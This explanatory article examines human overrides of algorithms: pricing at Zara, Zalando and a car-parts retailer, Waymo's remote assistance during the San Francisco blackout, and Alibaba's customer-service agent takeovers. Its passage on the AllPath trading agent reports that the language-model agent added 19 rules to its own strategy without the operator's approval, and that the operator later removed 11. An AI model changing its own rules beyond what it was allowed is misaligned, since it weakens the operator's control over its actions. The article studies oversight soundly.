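People with the final say did better than both automated versions. They could step in when the language model reasoned badly, such as when it failed to detect that an order had been lost. Occasional guidance did not bring the same benefit. Baek and colleagues estimate that, depending on the product, at least 30% to 60% of participants did better with the AI than either they or the AI would have done alone.

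However, the players had an easier job than Alibaba's buyers. They managed one product at a time and could see the language model's reasoning. Some orders in the game arrived late or never, but this did not depend on the size of the order. A player who panicked and ordered twice as much might end up with unsold stock, but would not have to wait longer for the delivery.

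## Human overrides in pricing, product allocation and trading

Alibaba now leaves most of its own stock orders to an algorithm, but many companies let managers override an algorithm's prices or product choices. An override adds information if the manager knows something the algorithm doesn't, such as that a rival shop is about to close, but adds noise if it comes from habit, guesswork or panic, as when buyers over-ordered during lockdowns. If the algorithm learns from the results, an override can also affect its later decisions.

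### Learning from prices that a manager changed

Maxime Cohen, Liting Chen, Sentao Miao and Yining Wang have developed a theoretical framework for this situation. An algorithm recommends a price, the manager accepts or replaces it, and the algorithm updates its recommendations from the sales that follow. In simple notation:

price charged: p = h(r, x)

sales: d = D(p, x) + chance

Here r is the recommended price, x is everything that affects demand, h is the manager's decision and D is the demand at the price charged. The algorithm must estimate D, but it may have data on only part of x.

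According to *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a summary from CRA, the consulting firm where Cohen works, the manager and the algorithm together can do better than either alone. The manager's judgment has to differ enough from the algorithm's to improve what the algorithm learns, without being so biased that it cancels out the algorithm's advantages. Early overrides are valuable because they improve learning, while later ones are valuable mainly when they correct the algorithm's errors.

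Most pricing systems with human overrides do not use reinforcement learning in the strict sense, in which an agent learns by trial and error and takes account of how each decision affects later ones. Alibaba's ordering agents fit this definition, and *Dynamic Pricing on E-commerce Platform with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies the same approach to prices. The algorithm that Cohen and colleagues study is closely related, because it learns from the sales at the prices charged. Contextual bandits are also closely related, since they learn by trial and error but treat each decision as separate. The retail tools described below, used at Zara, Zalando and a car parts company, are less similar because they forecast demand or optimise decisions. Experiments with these tools can show whether managers' overrides were good, but not how a reinforcement learning agent would have learned from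 those overrides.

### How a good override can teach the wrong lesson

Suppose a shop near a football stadium sells 100 − 5p scarves on an ordinary day and 140 − 5p on a match day, where p is the price in dollars. The algorithm doesn't have the match schedule, so it recommends $10 every day, which is the best price for ordinary days. The manager knows the schedule and raises the price to $14 on match days.

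| Manager's override | Sales | Revenue | Change from charging $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14 on a match day | 70 | $980 | +$80 |
| $14 on an ordinary day, for no good reason | 30 | $420 | −$80 |

The match-day override earns more money, but it distorts the data. The algorithm's records contain sales of 50 scarves at $10 on ordinary days and 70 at $14 on match days. A straight line through these points is

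sales = 5p

so the algorithm concludes that each extra dollar sells five more scarves, when it really sells five fewer. If it then recommends $14 on ordinary days, it loses $80 a day, as much as the override gained on the match day.

The pointless override, by contrast, loses $80 but shows the true effect of price, because both sales figures, 50 at $10 and 30 at $14, come from ordinary days. An override can therefore improve the combined results of the manager and the algorithm today while making the algorithm worse at working alone.

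Robot arms that learn from takeovers can have a similar problem when the operator sees something the camera doesn't. The problem is harder to notice with prices because nobody sees how many scarves the shop would have sold at the other price.

When a manager overrides a pricing algorithm, the algorithm must record the price the manager actually charged. *Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* (Miroshnichenko, 2026) describes a system that records both this price and the recommended one. The system uses the charged price to estimate demand. It gives overridden nights less weight because it is unclear whether the revenue came from the algorithm's recommendation or the manager's change.

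Miroshnichenko also argues that a new algorithm can learn from an old system's prices without correction, provided the same person approved prices under both. But suppose the manager accepts 80% of recommendations, and the old system always recommended $100 while the new one always recommends $120. At least 80% of nights would have cost $100 before and $120 now, so the two sets of prices would not match. In data from a two-room rental property, a statistical test comparing old and new prices gave a p-value of 0.000. Miroshnichenko treats this as a strong match, but such a low p-value is evidence that the prices differ.

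The simplest remedy in the scarf example is to give the algorithm the match schedule. When managers can't put what they know into data, the shop can make small price changes at random. If one day in five is a match day and the shop randomly charges $9 or $11, it would sell an average of 63 scarves at $9 and 53 at $11. This difference shows the true effect of price, a loss of five scarves per extra dollar, because match days are equally common at both prices. The method works only if the manager doesn't override the random prices.

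*Localized exploration in contextual dynamic pricing achieves dimension-free regret* (2024) cites earlier work that used small price changes to counter this kind of distortion, known as endogeneity. *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations* instead uses the delays that often occur before hotel managers act on a recommendation. These delays cause price differences that don't simply reflect demand, which helps separate price from demand.

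### Why early overrides can be worth their cost

An algorithm can also fail to learn because the prices it chooses reveal too little about demand. Suppose it is pricing a new lamp and assigns equal probability to two formulas for weekly sales at a price of p dollars: 72 − 2p if customers care little about the price, and 120 − 6p if they care a lot. The average is 96 − 4p, so expected revenue is highest at $12. But both formulas predict 48 sales at that price, so the algorithm could charge $12 for years without learning which is right.

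If a manager charges $15 for a week, sales of about 42 units suggest that the first description is correct, and sales of about 30 suggest the second. The test costs $36 in expected revenue. Afterwards, the algorithm can charge $18 and earn $648 a week if the first description is correct, or charge $10 and earn $600 if the second is, instead of earning $576 in either case.

The example also shows why the manager's judgment has to differ from the algorithm's without being too biased. A manager who always accepts $12 adds nothing, while one who always insists on $15 will lose $150 a week if the best price is $10. Once the algorithm has found the right price, further overrides only reduce revenue unless demand changes. After a lasting shift in demand, the algorithm's old data may lead it to the wrong price, and overrides could again help it learn.

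### New and old car parts

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha tested overrides at a US retailer of replacement car parts. The company's algorithm flagged products that were selling poorly so that stores could replace them. It forecast sales at each store from local car registrations, the weather and the product's sales history. Buyers rejected more than half of the algorithm's recommendations and kept the products on the shelves.

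George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* describes a 12-month experiment covering more than 30,000 products. Some stores followed the buyers' overrides, while a random selection of other stores ignored them. The stores that followed the overrides were 5.77% less profitable.

The effect of overrides depended on the age of the product. For growth-stage products, which were new to the market, overrides raised profit by more than 23%. The algorithm did better on mature and declining products, which made up the great majority of the range, and this explains the overall loss. If new products accounted for 10% of profit, for example, overrides must have reduced profit on the rest by about 9%.

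The algorithm had little sales history for new products, but buyers could ask suppliers how those products were selling. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets replacement parts from a dealer, who buys them from the manufacturer, so the manufacturer knows about early demand before independent retailers do. Interviews confirmed that buyers and suppliers often share such information, but the experiment didn't test whether this information made the overrides profitable.

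A new product is an unfamiliar situation for the algorithm, so the result gives some reason to expect human judgment to help when conditions change. But buyers need a source of information about the change. Suppliers might know which parts owners were buying if a new kind of car suddenly became popular, but they might know no more than the algorithm if a storm closed roads across the country.

George Mason University suggests that buyers could choose which products the company sells, and the algorithm could then decide which stores get them. Buyers could still use what they learn from suppliers but wouldn't have to judge thousands of combinations of products and stores.

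Salespeople may also apply their own pricing rules inconsistently. *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions* describes a model of each salesperson at an aluminium retailer, trained on that person's past prices. In a field experiment, showing salespeople their own model's recommendations raised profits, even though the models lacked the salespeople's private information. Some of the salespeople's departures from their usual pricing were therefore probably noise.

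The value of a person's judgment also depends on how good the algorithm is. Columbia Business School, describing research on car loans, reports that local salespeople add a lot of value when a company sets its central prices badly, but much less when it uses data well.

### Cutting prices too early at Zara

Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, introduced an algorithm that recommends prices for its clearance sales. In a 2008 pilot, it increased revenue by almost 6%. But *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023), which used data from seven sales campaigns, found that managers often ignored its recommendations after the wider launch in 2010.

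Zara's managers were used to weekly stock reports and wanted to clear the shelves quickly. The algorithm was designed to maximise revenue over the whole sale, which sometimes meant keeping prices higher at first. Suppose a shop could sell 100 coats at €20 in the first week, or sell 60 at €30 and the rest later at €15. The first option would earn €2,000 and the second €2,400. A manager who looks only at the remaining stock may cut the price too soon. Zara didn't allow prices to rise again during the sale, so the manager couldn't undo this mistake.

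The data fit this explanation. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each extra week that the stock was likely to last was associated with a 2.3% rise in the probability of an override. Each extra price to set added to managers' work and was associated with a 6.8% rise. Franchise managers showed a weak tendency to follow the algorithm more when they had many prices to set.

Managers who overrode the algorithm more often earned less revenue, according to *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023), published by IESE, the business school where one of the researchers works. This alone doesn't prove that overrides reduced revenue, since managers might have overridden more often in difficult markets. But the pilot result and the managers' focus on stock make it plausible that many overrides did harm.

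Zara first showed managers the revenue measure that the algorithm was maximising, but this had no significant effect. Zara then added a reference point to show whether the revenue was good or bad. With both changes, the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed rose by 9.5 percentage points from 46.4%, and total revenue increased. The changes improved the managers' decisions while still letting them override the algorithm.

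### Predicting which overrides will help

The online fashion retailer Zalando tested whether it could block bad overrides and keep good ones. Its algorithm forecasts demand and chooses discounts from 0% to 70% for each product and country. Category managers, who specialise in areas such as men's outdoor sportswear, can override the algorithm with lower prices. They may know about fashion trends that the data doesn't yet show, but they have to choose the same discount for every country.

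Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, scored each proposed override by comparing the profit margin that Zalando's systems predicted for the human's price with the one they predicted for the algorithm's. Their first experiment covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries over 15 days. They included only the worst-scoring half of the overrides and blocked a random selection of these without telling the managers.

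The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries over 13 days and blocked overrides regardless of their score. The table shows the effect on products that managers had tried to reprice.

| Blocked overrides | Price | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-scoring half | +30% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| All | +14% | −39% | −38% | No significant change |

The 237% increase probably looks so large because these products earned little profit under the managers' prices. A two-week test may also be too short to include the cost of discounting unsold clothes at the end of the season.

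In the second experiment, blocking the better-scoring half of overrides reduced profit. Blocking the worse-scoring half seemed to increase it, but the increase was not statistically significant. Zalando could therefore gain more by blocking selected overrides than by blocking or allowing them all.

The score has a weakness in a volatile environment because it relies on Zalando's own forecasts. If a celebrity scandal makes a shoe unfashionable overnight and the manager cuts the price, the override gets a bad score because the forecast still predicts strong demand. A filter that works well on average could therefore block an override when the manager has information the algorithm lacks. The experiments didn't test such cases separately.

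### Limits set in advance

A company can also use human knowledge without having managers approve each price. Some automatic pricing tools have set absurd prices, such as $23 million for a textbook or £0.01 for thousands of products. A person could have prevented both errors by setting upper and lower limits in advance.

Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, call such a limit a guardrail. With an upper limit, the final price is

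final price = min(algorithm's price, human limit)

In one example, an algorithm recommends $5.10 for a gallon of petrol. The station manager thinks $5.00 is the most the station can charge, because a competitor around the corner charges $4.80, so the station charges $5.00. If the algorithm had recommended $4.95, the limit would have had no effect.

The guardrail's value depends on how far the algorithm's price is from the best one. The figures below are illustrative.

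| Situation | Best price | Algorithm's price | Price with $5.00 limit | Error without → with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm has little data | $4.90 | $5.10 | $5.00 | 20 → 10 cents |
| Algorithm has plenty of data | $4.90 | $4.91 | $4.91 | 1 → 1 cent |
| Oil price has risen | $5.30 | $5.28 | $5.00 | 2 → 30 cents |

Chen and colleagues showed that a guardrail usually adds nothing if the algorithm gets closer to the best decision as it collects data and the human's knowledge doesn't improve. They also identified three situations where a guardrail can help even with plenty of data.

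The first is competition that the algorithm doesn't properly take into account, for instance because it has no data on a nearby station's prices. Overriding the algorithm to match a competitor's lower price can help if that price is close to the equilibrium, at which neither station would gain by changing its price alone.

The second is a wrong model of demand. An algorithm might assume that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, when they actually drop sharply above a certain price. A manager who remembers which past price earned the most doesn't depend on that assumption. *Dynamic Learning and Pricing with Model Misspecification* (Nambiar, Wang and Simchi-Levi) studies the same kind of error in algorithms that learn while they set prices.

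The third case is contaminated data, such as wrongly recorded sales. Human rules of thumb depend less on any single entry, so they can limit the damage if the contamination is serious enough. Data distorted by overrides may make such rules useful too. In the scarf example, an $11 cap on ordinary days would have prevented the algorithm from charging $14. Chen and colleagues worked out these three cases for linear regression, which fits a straight line to past data, and not for reinforcement learning.

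Like DeepStock's ordering rules, guardrails can cover every product at once in a sudden shock, and people can set them calmly beforehand. But the oil price example shows that a limit that was sensible before a lasting shift can do harm afterwards. Someone needs to review the limit, and an alert when the algorithm keeps reaching it could prompt them to do so. If a price limit stays too low, the algorithm can't learn how customers would respond to higher prices.

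### A trading agent that waits for approval

Zhang and Li (2026), in *AllPath*, describe a language-model agent that trades shares with simulated money at real market prices and proposes changes to its own strategies each night. For the first two and a half weeks, the operator had to approve these changes. Approval took a median of 8.8 hours, so most changes waited until the next morning, and the longest wait was 80.7 hours, over a weekend. For the next five weeks, the nightly changes took effect within about two minutes, while changes the agent proposed in chats with the operator still needed approval. Over the whole period, the operator vetoed three changes and the automatic checks rejected none. Two of the vetoed changes would have had the agent buy after prices had risen, when the operator expected them to fall again. The operator also removed 11 of the 19 rules the agent had added without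 approval, after a median of eight days. Large losses would have returned control of the nightly changes to the operator, but this safeguard was never triggered. The study covered a single deployment with no control group, and its only operator was one of the researchers. Zhang and Li did not report the agent's returns, so it is unclear whether the vetoes or the delays made or lost money.

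## Robotaxis waiting for remote help in the San Francisco blackout

The trading agent's changes could wait until morning for approval, but a driverless taxi that waits at a junction holds up the traffic behind it. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, sent their remote helpers so many requests that the answers came late, and some cars blocked the streets while they waited.

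Waymo's cars are not pure reinforcement learning agents. The company's account of the blackout, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, does not mention reinforcement learning. It describes a rule for dark traffic lights and confirmation checks that the company set up early in its deployment, so people chose at least part of the behaviour that caused trouble. The case shows how a fleet and its human helpers cope with a sudden change, but it offers little evidence about how agents learn.

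### From noon to six o'clock

According to Fortune, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, roughly 30% of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer.

Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the state regulator that some traffic signals were out from about noon but caused its cars no notable problems for hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

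The power cuts peaked at around 3 p.m., according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, but requests for help surged two hours later, so the number of dark traffic lights doesn't fully explain the timing. The sun sets shortly before 5 p.m. in San Francisco in late December, and darkness and evening traffic may have led the cars to request help more often, although Waymo doesn't offer this explanation.

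At least three of the stalled cars also directly hindered emergency services, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire. Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's emergency department, told a hearing that city staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

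### Cars or stoppages

SFCTA's figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis is the number of stoppages, not cars. Waymo at first refused to give a number, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo disclosed 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars entered the affected area, an average of about 1.9 stoppages per car.

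Some of these long stops happened in ordinary traffic jams rather than at dark traffic lights, and Waymo says it can't always tell whether a car needed the remote help. Even if all of them had happened at dark lights, there would have been at most 23 for every 100 dark lights the cars crossed.

In over 96% of the stoppages, the car eventually drove on by itself. The other stoppages match the 63 cases in which, according to SFCTA, someone had to retrieve a car by hand. Waymo knows of two cars that first responders moved, but Carroll said city crews had moved many. The count doesn't distinguish a two-minute stop on a quiet street from a 40-minute one in front of an ambulance, and Waymo declined to tell the city how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

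### What the remote workers can do

In a February 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, Waymo said the remote workers answer questions from the cars but don't monitor them. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a question, and the next free worker with the right training answers it, on average within seconds. The questions range from whether a car is clean to which path it should take around an obstacle. The car can reject the advice, and it usually resolves the question itself before an answer arrives.

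The workers can't steer, brake or accelerate. A specialist team has a tool that can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but had never used it outside training. Remote help at Waymo is therefore agent-gated, and workers answer the car's questions rather than take control. If a car rejects the advice or can't act on it, somebody has to go to it in person.

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote workers are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. This can be enough because workers can answer each car's question quickly.

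The arrangement also depends on cars being able to wait safely. The label "level 4" is for cars that can handle their own failures without a human ready to take over. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes that a car that pauses in a live lane, when a human driver wouldn't, arguably shouldn't count as level 4.

### How a queue forms

The following figures are invented. Suppose 3,000 cars each send one request an hour, at times that have nothing to do with one another. The workers receive 50 requests a minute on average, and in about 95% of minutes the number is between 36 and 64. Sixty workers who need 30 seconds for each request can answer

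60 × 2 = 120 requests a minute

so they are idle more than half the time and nearly every car gets an immediate answer.

Then the lights go out and the cars send 200 requests a minute. The backlog grows by 80 a minute and reaches 800 after ten minutes. A new request has to wait

800 / 120 ≈ 6.7 minutes

or nearly seven. If the power came back at that moment and requests fell to 50 a minute, the workers would still need more than 11 minutes to clear the backlog.

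A real queue would probably grow more slowly, since a waiting car doesn't send another request. But that car may block others behind it, which then need help too.

On an ordinary day, one robotaxi needing help doesn't make another more likely to need it, so requests are spread out and a small staff can serve a large fleet. In a blackout, the same failed traffic lights cause problems for many cars at once, and their requests together use up spare capacity that seemed ample the day before. An attention budget like the one in the grid competition wouldn't prevent this, because each car may send only one request and so stay within its budget.

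Smith speculates that poor handling of the queue could have lengthened the delays further. Some robotaxis were blocking others. If a worker answers a request from the car at the back first, that car still can't move, and the answer may be out of date by the time the car in front has gone.

### When to stop the service

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He thought the company should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began to have trouble.

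In the invented example, stopping after two minutes would leave a backlog of 160 requests and a wait of 80 seconds. Waymo stopped about 55 minutes after its requests surged. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, told the city hearing that its protocol was to get passengers to their destinations, so it did not immediately cancel trips in progress. Waymo also found that the power company's estimates of when the lights would return had been too early.

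Suspending a service doesn't clear the road at once, because the cars still have to drive past dark traffic lights to reach a depot or parking place. A company therefore has to suspend service while its workers still have time to help the cars leave. Waymo has since added an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase.

### More decisive cars, triage and more staff

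Waymo's main remedy is to have its cars ask for remote help less often. Staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more reason to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop without asking. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). In the example, halving the requests from 200 to 100 a minute would prevent a backlog, which would otherwise require 40 more workers.

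But the questions were meant to catch mistakes. Whether the cars can safely do without them depends on how often a worker's answer would have prevented one, and Waymo treats that figure as confidential. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies he questioned refused to say how often remote workers help their cars.

A more decisive car could go wrong in at least one situation. During the blackout, police directed traffic at some junctions, where drivers should follow the officer instead of the four-way-stop rule. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reported that Waymo recalled its robotaxis for a software update in November 2026, partly because of problems at junctions where people direct traffic by hand.

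Waymo also told the city that it had created a form of triage, which puts urgent problems first. Triage can change who waits, though it doesn't shorten the queue. If 40 of the 800 waiting cars were blocking emergency vehicles and 40 of the 60 workers each took one of those cars next, all 40 would have an answer 30 seconds later. But the workers would have to know which cars these were. A car may not detect that it is blocking an ambulance, and city staff who did know were on hold on the hotline.

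Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing, also said Waymo needed a larger staff that it could expand quickly in an emergency. Waymo declined to say when it would increase its capacity. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, she and Koopman also call for extra permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size. Koopman worries about an earthquake, which could stop far more cars and cause far more emergencies. It might also cut the cars' connection to their remote helpers, and then extra staff would not help. Waymo says its cars can find a place to pull over by themselves if that happens, but rubble or gridlock could make that difficult.

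In its filing, Waymo told the regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that new rules needed to address, because its cars had handled the vast majority of dark signals successfully. That fairly describes how the cars performed individually, but it doesn't answer Koopman's criticism of what happens when a small share of a large fleet gets stuck at the same time.

### Learning from the answers

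Engineers developed the blackout software after studying the event. Nothing in Waymo's account suggests that the cars learned it from the remote workers' answers, so the software is not evidence that intervention made the driving system itself more robust.

Motional told Senator Markey that plans reviewed by its remote staff can become training data, which is intended to reduce the need for help. About 90% of its remote sessions involved unusual stationary obstacles in 2022, compared with about 6% by March 2026. Motional credits better lane changing and obstacle avoidance, but doesn't say how much of the improvement came from training on human answers. Because the figures are shares of all sessions, they also don't show whether sessions about obstacles became less frequent. If those sessions had stayed at 90 a day while other sessions rose from 10 to 1,410, the share would still have fallen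 from 90% to 6%.

### Later disruptions

Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. Neither remote advice nor better rules for dark traffic lights can help a car with an empty battery.

When a storm flooded streets on 18 November 2026, several robotaxis got stuck and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*), and Waymo paused its service. This time it had followed the storm in advance and reduced its fleet before the pause at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. That suggests the company had become readier to take cars off the road early, as Koopman had recommended, although the storm, unlike the substation fire, had been forecast.

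Neither event put out traffic lights across a large part of the city, so they didn't test the changes Waymo made for blackouts.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

A prompt answer can also do harm. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car with nobody inside met a school bus that was picking up children. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended its stop arms, so the law required traffic to stop.

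The car was the first vehicle travelling in its direction to stop. It then sent a remote worker a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The NTSB is investigating this and similar incidents and has not yet determined the cause.

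The car was right to stop, and the human's answer reversed that decision. In the error calculation at the start, this would count as a good decision wrongly overridden. Waymo's cars can reject unsafe advice, but this safeguard works better for some questions than others. If a worker suggests a path and a cyclist rides into it, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. But when the car needs help identifying something, it has little basis for rejecting the worker's answer.

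One incident can't show how often remote workers are wrong, but it does suggest that judging remote help by response time alone is risky, since workers rushing to clear a backlog might make more such mistakes. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) says what matters is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together.

### Taking over from a customer service agent

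An experiment at Alibaba measured what people can still fix when they step in at different points. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 647 customer service workers on Taobao, the company's main online marketplace, who handled 680,676 chats in August 2024. For the second half of the month, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised an AI agent that handled standard problems, while they answered other customers themselves. The other 345 answered everyone themselves. The agent was a language model, and the researchers do not describe it as a reinforcement learning system.

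An algorithm called in a supervisor when the agent couldn't handle a problem or the customer seemed frustrated. Supervisors could also take over on their own. Either way, they finished the chat. The table compares each kind of chat with similar ones that people handled from start to finish.

| What led to the takeover | Chats | Length of chat | Customers back within a week about the same issue | Rating, on a scale of 1 to 5 |
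|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm: problem beyond the agent | 4,879 | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm: frustrated customer | 954 | +50% | +6 percentage points | −0.93 |
| Supervisor's own decision | 1,362 | +10% | −3 points, weak evidence | −0.52 |
| No takeover | 3,874 | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

(The paper gives slightly different changes in length, such as 40.8% instead of 50%, because it reads the coefficients of a logarithmic model directly as percentages.)

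After technical failures, workers preserved service quality, although the chats took longer. They did much worse when the customer was already frustrated. They also seemed to try less hard in these chats, sending an average of 8.9 messages, against 10.0 after a technical failure, and offering fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues think the workers saw little chance of rescuing these chats. The alarm for frustration typically came late, while supervisors who acted on their own initiative stepped in earlier and lost less of the customer's goodwill.

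The evidence for early intervention is weaker than the random assignment of workers might suggest, because neither the type of failure nor the moment of takeover was assigned at random. The researchers matched chats on features such as the type of problem and how long the customer had used the platform, but frustration develops during the chat. The 954 frustrated customers were therefore compared with a group that included many contented ones, and some of the drop in ratings would probably remain even if the takeover had been perfect. Supervisors may also have chosen to enter the chats they thought they could save.

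Ratings fell by nearly as much when the agent solved the problem alone, even though those customers were no more likely to come back. So some of the dissatisfaction may have come from talking to a machine, which a human taking over later can't undo.

With the agent doing part of the work, the supervisors spent less time away from the chats they handled themselves, and ratings for those chats rose slightly, by 0.09 points. But agent chats made up less than a tenth of the total, and a supervisor with many more of them might have less attention to spare and notice a frustrated customer later. Alibaba could measure the value of stepping in early by making the frustration alarm more sensitive in a random selection of chats.
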